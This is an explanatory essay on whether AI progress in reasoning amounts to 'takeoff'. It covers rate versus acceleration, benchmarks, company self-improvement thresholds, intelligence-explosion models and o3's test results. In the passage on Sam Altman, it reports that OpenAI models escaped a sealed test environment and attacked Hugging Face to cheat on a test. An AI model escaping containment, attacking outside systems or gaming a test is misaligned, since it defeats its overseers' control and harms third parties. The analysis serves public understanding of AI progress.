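# Is rapid AI progress in reasoning a takeoff? What single impressive results can and cannot show

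## The claim of takeoff and the ways AI progress is measured

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means a period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI is improving AI. Systems that help their developers build better systems would shorten the wait for the next generation, which would help even more, and the cycle would repeat. The idea is about sixty years old, but in 2026 it moved from philosophy and forecasting into the news, when the heads of several AI companies announced that something like it had begun. Fast progress at a steady rate is not takeoff, even if it produces startling results, so telling the two apart requires measuring whether progress is speeding up.

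### The claim in its holders' words

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in autumn 2025 that AI would rapidly eliminate desk jobs, as the OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement* (2025) records. His best-known phrase for the change comes from an interview with the podcast Moonshots: "I call AI and robotics the supersonic tsunami." A little later he said, "We're in the singularity." Singju Post (2026) dates the interview to 6 January 2026, though Musk refers in it to 2026 as next year. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across all kinds of mental work) in 2026, and thought AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He expected AI to improve tenfold a year for the foreseeable future.

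"Singularity" is an older and looser term than "takeoff". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and describes it as a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technology.

Musk applied the word "singularity" to different kinds of events. At the end of January 2026, he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another. Ma (2026) cautioned in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of the most sensational posts. By the summer, according to Live Science, Musk was pointing to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

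On 20 November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. On 22 November, Musk called the proof another stunning achievement of superintelligence, as 凤凰网 reported from China in *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026). He also wrote that day: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety gain in Tesla's self-driving software too, according to srmanuel's forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), which relays a news report.

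On 25 July, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark alongside the breach. Altman supported his claim by recalling that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", had described a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine, which is a much weaker claim than runaway progress.

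In August OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a new model that the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported the briefings and quoted Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that humanity stands in "the foothills of the singularity". Axios judged that AI was not yet improving itself independently, since people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

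Critics mostly argued that the feats did not support the conclusion. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that "none of them has actually defined what they mean", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models in the Hugging Face breach were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more sympathetic. He saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but in systems that stop learning once in use, so working with them is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

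### Where the idea of takeoff comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". A machine that surpassed every person in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His argument does not establish how fast the explosion would run, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

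Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the argument to a wider public in a 1993 essay on the coming singularity. He expected an "intellectual runaway" faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible. By 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating "hard takeoff", meaning an explosion too fast for anyone to react to.

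Bostrom put the vocabulary in order in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff, for him, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He also wrote down what the speed depends on:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power grows with its ability. Whether progress then explodes depends on recalcitrance, which cancels the gain if it rises just as quickly. Much of the later dispute about takeoff is about this ratio.

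In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff by economic output rather than intelligence. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate for the world economy. Anyone can check this definition against statistics, but the statistics may arrive long after the change inside the laboratories.

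### Level, rate and acceleration

The statements by Musk and Altman do not distinguish between the claims that AI progress is fast, that it is getting faster, and that AI's own contribution to AI research is what makes it faster. Takeoff requires the third. In terms of cars, one doing 150 kilometres an hour is fast, while one that has gone from 100 to 120 in the last few minutes is speeding up, although it is slower than the first. The third claim corresponds to a car whose engine delivers more power the faster the car moves, so that it speeds up even though the driver's foot stays still.

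One AI result shows a level of ability, two dated results on the same scale give a rate of progress, and at least three are needed to show acceleration, a change in that rate. A driver without a speedometer can work out speed in the same way from the kilometre posts beside the road. Passing post 40 at noon shows only where the car is. Passing post 50 at 12:06 gives an average speed of 100 kilometres an hour. Passing post 60 at 12:11 gives a second average speed, 120, which shows that the car has sped up.

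Three measurements are a bare minimum. Every measurement has some error, so two successive rates will nearly always differ a little by chance. It takes many points to show that a difference is real, and with too few, a curve can fit perfectly without showing a real trend. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an essay that fits runaway curves to several AI statistics, concedes that one of them has only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers would fit exactly whatever their values. The last stretch of the line will also look steep, even when the underlying rate has not changed, if people report successes and not failures or pick the latest point because it astonished them.

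The choice of scale matters as much as the number of points. A quantity that grows tenfold a year goes from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. Its yearly gains of 9, 90 and 900 look like acceleration, but the growth factor is constant, and the values form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. The useful measure for such growth is the doubling time, and growth accelerates when the doubling time shrinks. Exponential growth can feel like a turning point at any time, so the feeling is not evidence of one. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any position on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you".

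By this standard Musk's own figure of a tenfold improvement every year describes a very high steady rate. So does most of what he told Moonshots about humanoid robots, whose usefulness he called a "triple exponential" because software, chips and dexterity all improve at once. Multiplying exponentials yields another exponential:

e^(at) × e^(bt) × e^(ct) = e^((a+b+c)t)

The new rate, a + b + c, is higher than any of the three and is also constant. The feedback he added, robots that build robots, is the part that might raise the rate over time, and he described it as "not right now but will be".

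In March 2026, Peter Diamandis, the host of Moonshots, gave figures in Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami*, many of them about money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $19 billion by about the middle of March. It grew roughly 20% a month during 2025 and 35% a month afterwards, so these three values do show revenue growth accelerating. But revenue can jump when a product becomes good enough for businesses to find it worth paying for, even if its abilities are improving no faster than before.

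Even many measurements of AI progress over time cannot establish that AI is causing the acceleration. Companies have enormously increased the computing power, money and staff they put into AI, and this may explain the acceleration instead. Showing that AI is the cause requires evidence from inside the research process: how much of the work AI does, how much more researchers achieve with it, and whether progress would have sped up anyway with the same inputs.

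Yudkowsky has given the most careful argument from a single result to takeoff, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it at length. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He adds that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, and that a week earlier forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035. The advance naming addresses the selection effect, since nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis after seeing that AI could solve it. The missed forecast is weaker evidence, because forecasters would be just as surprised if they had underestimated a steady rate of progress as if they had missed an acceleration. The argument depends mainly on whether the methods generalise. Software can check each step of a formal proof and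 determine whether it is valid, while a new way of training AI may need a long and expensive run before anyone knows whether it is better. How far success in proving theorems carries over to improving AI training is an empirical question that the proof alone cannot settle.

### What the measures measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 doctoral-level questions across many subjects, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that test whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar skill. The score is usually a percentage, and its floor and ceiling distort the picture of progress. A model whose ability rises in equal steps might score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Seen alone, the first three scores would look like a dramatic acceleration and the last three like a stall. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all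 score so close to the top that it no longer tells them apart.

Many of the disputed results come from reasoning models. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make a reasoning model, developers train a language model further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to write out long intermediate work before it answers. This method works best for verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, such as formal proofs or code with tests. Reasoning models also complicate measurement, because the same model often scores higher when it is allowed to work longer. A jump in scores between two models can therefore reflect more work per question as well as a better model.

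The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines results from many benchmarks by means of a statistical model. The model gives each AI system an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

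Because some systems have taken both older and newer tests, the method can place two systems on one scale even if they never took the same test. On a given benchmark, equal increases in C always add the same amount to the log odds of success, so the limits of 0% and 100% no longer bend the trend line. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius, so it makes no sense to call one model 10% more able than another, but points gained per year are a meaningful rate. Analysts plot the frontier, which is the best score any model has reached by each date. They then look for a trend break, a date after which the slope is different, such as the one Epoch found in 2024.

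The research organisation METR measures AI ability as a time horizon, expressed in hours and minutes. METR has skilled people carry out a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it is 80%. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. Since the measure has no ceiling, steady exponential progress appears as a constant doubling time. In practice, the tasks limit what can be measured, because METR needs problems long enough that the best models fail at them, and people willing to spend days solving them.

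## What rate of improvement would count as takeoff

Anyone who chooses a standard for takeoff after seeing the results can make it fit them, so the most useful standards are those set in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a safety policy that specifies a pace of AI progress, or a degree of automation in AI research, at which the company would treat its models as far more dangerous. These thresholds mostly concern how fast progress is. Researchers have a simple mathematical model of whether progress would then keep getting faster, which depends on how hard AI software is to improve.

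### The companies' thresholds

The most precise threshold is "Automated R&D" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the present one, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall abilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the speed-up is "substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering work, and not to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

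Extended progress means progress over at least three model generations, which prevents one unusually large jump from setting the baseline. The policy sets no minimum period for the new, faster rate and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed on fairly early evidence.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. A year at double the rate would then multiply it by 9 × 9, which is 81-fold growth, not 18-fold.

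Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. The labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done, would then have to be four to nine. It would also have to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra puts the uplift needed after several months of doubled progress at perhaps ten, and calls the figure very uncertain. If labour counted for a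 third instead of half, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour rather than nine.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed a case that had come up in discussion at Anthropic, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stays constant or even falls because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the slowdown might go on cancelling AI's contribution. That decision brings the threshold close to the meaning of takeoff. However, if a chip shortage kept the overall rate flat, AI's contribution could grow for some time, and the test would not detect it until the shortage ended. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently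 meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model meets the High threshold if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024. This describes how much help researchers get and implies no particular pace of progress. The Critical threshold is recursive self-improvement, indicated either by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until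 it has specified adequate safeguards.

The framework's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026. In November, OpenAI was still grading models as High or Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet the High threshold for self-improvement.

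The May 2026 essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold comes too late, since it requires a fivefold pace where Anthropic requires a twofold one. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress at the old rate, and much of what the threshold is supposed to guard against could happen before OpenAI confirmed it had been crossed. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself and that the framework defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". These criticisms are fair, although a fivefold pace has the advantage that hiring and new chips could hardly explain it. The essay proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. An outside body could check that more easily, but it is a level of ability rather than a rate of improvement, and a model could reach it through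 steady progress.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published 17 April 2026) defines "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML stands for machine learning) as the point at which people have used a model to accelerate AI development, with the result of "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A higher threshold, "ML R&D automation level 1", requires a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google's acceleration threshold is stricter than Anthropic's about the cause, since the model must have produced the acceleration. But Google gives no number for "substantially", so an outsider with perfect data on the pace of progress still could not tell whether Google had crossed the acceleration threshold.

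### The thresholds in benchmark terms

None of the three companies states its threshold in points on a public index, but the thresholds are easy to convert. The table uses earlier trends of 14 points a year for an index and a doubling every seven months for a time horizon. Doubling the index's pace means 28 points a year. For a time horizon, the pace is the number of doublings per year, so doubling it cuts the doubling time to three and a half months.

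| Pace of progress | Index points per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 14 | 7 months |
| 1.75 times as fast | 24.5 | 4 months |
| Twice as fast (Anthropic's threshold) | 28 | 3.5 months |
| Five times as fast (OpenAI's Critical threshold, if the earlier trend is that of 2024) | 70 | 1.4 months |

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, about the change METR has reported, therefore falls just short of Anthropic's factor of two. A doubled pace would also take time to detect on the index. After three months at 28 points a year, the frontier would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, a gap that one unusually good model could produce. After a year the gap would be 14 points.

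### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Every row of the table describes steady exponential growth. A time horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. It could keep growing this way indefinitely without speeding up in the sense that matters for takeoff. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four and stays there, progress has accelerated once, and a chart with a logarithmic scale shows two straight lines that meet at a bend.

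Takeoff would require doubling times that keep shrinking. On the index, yearly gains would keep rising, for example from 14 points to 28 and then to 56. Such growth is faster than exponential, so it curves upward even on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.2, 2.56, about 2.05 and so on, and the total is

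4 + 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.8² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months. A horizon of one hour would reach 32 hours after 13.4 months and 1,024 hours, about half a working year, after 17.9 months. It would pass a million hours just before the end of month 20. With steady four-month doublings, it would reach 32 hours at the end of month 20.

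The two processes look similar at first. Two doublings take 7.2 months if the doubling time is shrinking and 8 months if it is steady, a difference of about three and a half weeks. Companies release new models months apart, and estimates of long time horizons have wide margins of error, so no one could tell the two processes apart from the early data. The difference becomes obvious only after several more doublings, when the faster process is already well under way.

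Doubling times can keep shrinking without the horizon ever becoming infinite. If successive doublings take 4 months, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the horizon is finite on every date even though it grows faster than exponentially. A claim that progress will "go vertical" in a particular month therefore depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink, which is much harder to measure than whether they are shrinking.

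### When automated research feeds itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines what could make doubling times keep shrinking. It supposes that AI systems do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so any further progress must come from software, which here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. If progress could keep accelerating under these conditions, the time needed to build chip factories would not prevent it.

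Full automation would immediately speed up progress, because the existing chips could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress after that depends on the balance between what Bostrom calls optimisation power and recalcitrance. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The number r measures this balance. It is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

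If r is 1, the next doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much work as the last one. But the last doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so the time needed stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work, and twice the workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. The general rule is

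time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Research speeds up if r is above 1, and the initial burst fades if r is below 1. The example in which each doubling takes 20% less time corresponds to an r of about 1.5. An r below 1 could still produce spectacular results for a while, since the initial jump from automation might be large. Progress could be several times faster than before automation even as it slowed down.

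Estimating r from history requires the growth rates of software efficiency and cumulative research effort, both of which are uncertain. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every nine, r is 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal estimate has the cost of running them halving every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running efficiency. Estimated doubling times in other fields range from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. Using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort, Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than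 effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

In a later Forethought paper from 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 3.6 it takes 39% less, and at 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long. Spreading the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale gives a chance of a little under 60% that r is above 1, so the estimates lean towards acceleration but are far from establishing it.

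The historical estimates of r could be too low or too high. They measure efficiency, the computing power needed for a given result, so they largely leave out new abilities, which Forethought thinks may have mattered more. If so, the true r is higher. But human researchers also had a rapidly growing supply of chips, and crediting all the progress to their labour makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply.

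The main objection to the model is that computing power for experiments is a bottleneck. A thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips, so most of their ideas would wait to be tested. Under Cotra's square-root rule, if labour and experiments count equally and the number of experiments cannot grow, doubling the workforce makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The value of r needed for acceleration then rises from 1 to 2, well above the central estimate.

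Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the workforce, the condition is again r above 1. This reply works for experiments that researchers can do on small models. It works less well if ideas can be shown to work only on the largest models, because the number of those runs hardly grows when the supply of chips is fixed. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can substitute for computing power. It readily could in one of their models but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, and the evidence does not yet show which model is right.

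Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of models may take months to train. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten the runs. However, a company that uses a twofold gain to train a model of the same quality in half the time cannot also use it to train a better one, so shorter runs would use up some of the improvement.

No real process could follow the 20-month example to its end. The twenty-first doubling would have to take 1.4 days and the thirtieth about four and a half hours, including all the experiments and training behind it. Software has limits too, since any task needs some minimum of computation. As researchers approach those limits, r must fall below 1, and doubling times would start to lengthen. Software efficiency could still grow a great deal before then. Ten doublings on the shrinking schedule would multiply it about a thousandfold in 18 months,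 while steady four-month doublings would take 40 months.

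## OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

In November 2024, news organisations reported that AI was hitting a wall. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Until then, companies had made language models better mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of this approach, told Reuters that its gains had levelled off, while Sam Altman posted, "there is no wall".

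Five weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3. Its predecessor, o1, the company's first reasoning model, had appeared in preview only in September. o3's most startling scores were on two benchmarks where earlier language models had done badly. One was FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI and that typically take a specialist several hours each. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved less than 2% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 solved a little over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration.

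The other was ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, did its own testing of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

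The size of this jump depends on what o3 is compared with. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, had scored 5%. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, o1's best result was 32%, and the researcher Jeremy Berman had reached 53% by combining a language model with an evolutionary search. A large pool of programs from ARC Prize's own competition could together solve 81% of another private set of puzzles, using little computation. Those programs were specialised for the puzzles, while o3 was a general model. However, OpenAI had included three-quarters of the public training puzzles in o3's training.

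o3 tried each puzzle 6 times on the smaller budget and 1,024 times on the larger one, using about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt in both cases. The extra attempts raised the score by 12 points. ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 a puzzle for the smaller budget and $4,560 for the larger, while a person could be hired for about $5. These are estimates, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an early figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles on the smaller budget, or about $17 each.

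Many experts saw the results as a turning point. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that AI had hit a wall and smashed through it. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called o3 "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores. He thought earlier models could only retrieve and apply memorised patterns, while o3 seemed to search through many possible lines of reasoning and build a new method for each puzzle. He acknowledged that his account of o3 was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how it worked.

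Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed at some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version then in preparation, even with a large computing budget.

### What the released model scored

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and outside tests gave much lower scores than those announced in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so even Chollet's forecast was too high.

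At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard. The answers o3 returned soonest were the most likely to be correct, and the puzzles it didn't answer tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. The 82% figure is therefore subject to a selection effect, because it mostly covers the easier puzzles.

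Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath. On 18 April it published a score of about 10% for the released model, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had hinted at one reason during the December broadcast, when its research chief Mark Chen said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation per question. BusinessGhana noted that in December OpenAI had also published a lower score, obtained using less computation, which matched Epoch AI's result.

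The two tests differed in other ways. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. The public model could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for use in products, and it had no direct training on the ARC puzzles. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and notes that OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

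There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a fact that became widely known only after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a reserved set. According to The Decoder, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI had given only a verbal promise not to train on the problems, but nobody has shown that it broke that promise.

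The lower scores are better evidence of progress than the December ones because they come from a product people could use at an ordinary price. They still show a large gain. The 53% on ARC-AGI-1 is well above o1's 32% and equals Berman's record with his specialised system, and the 10% on FrontierMath is at least five times what models had managed before o3. The new training method had improved performance, though by about half as much as the headlines suggested.

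### What the money bought

In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued against reading o3 as a burst of progress in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought. OpenAI and ARC Prize had plotted scores against computing cost on a logarithmic scale. On such a chart, a straight rising line means that each further gain of a few points costs several times as much as the last. Ord pointed out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much computation as the cheapest o1 run, and the expensive o3 run used more than a thousand times as much.

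Using early prices, Ord estimated that the expensive run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with $3 for a person. The price of o3 would have to fall a thousandfold to match. The cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold drop takes five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Ord concluded that OpenAI had shown what would be affordable around 2030, and that it was a mistake to treat the rise from 32% to 88% as three months of progress.

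His point about the comparison was right, but the price fell much faster than he expected. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $12 a puzzle, nearly 400 times less than ARC Prize's estimate for the expensive o3 run. At a fourfold drop each year, that decline would have taken more than four years. OpenAI's spending on o3 had achieved roughly this level of performance about a year before it became cheap. Some of the saving may come from training on similar puzzles, which had been public for years.

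Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that reached 87% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. Renting such chips for that long costs tens of dollars, while the expensive o3 run cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 easier puzzles. But the entrants had compressed an existing model and trained it further for the task, which shifted part of the cost from solving the puzzles to preparing the model.

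Test conditions still matter as much as they did for o3. ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. This time the higher score cost less to achieve, at $19,000 against $26,000. Because the model was the same in both tests, comparing the scores without accounting for the software would wrongly suggest a leap in ability.

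FrontierMath is also nearly solved, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 97.6% on its hardest tier. That score is from a corrected edition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, which makes it hard to measure progress by comparing o3's 25% with a recent score. Small choices can also change current scores by several points. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first listed a rival Anthropic model at 87.8% on the same test, then at 78% three hours later, and eventually at 83%.

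### Longer answers or larger tasks

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. OpenAI had not published the necessary data for o3, so he used two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier model that he assumed it was built on. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the length of its answers and looked at how far the older model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from training when answers are equally long. The rest of the gain came from longer answers, up to 30 times as long.

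| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A company pays for training once but for long answers every time someone uses the model, so if most progress came from longer answers, it would slow down once they became too expensive. In a second essay that month, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) concluded that the gains at a fixed answer length were too small to drive AI progress, and that people should expect advanced AI later than they otherwise would.

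Training was necessary for both parts of the improvement in his figures, not only for the small gains in the first column. The older model could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long, and reinforcement learning taught its successor to do so. The two columns mainly separate gains that add nothing to the cost of using the model from those that users pay for each time they use it.

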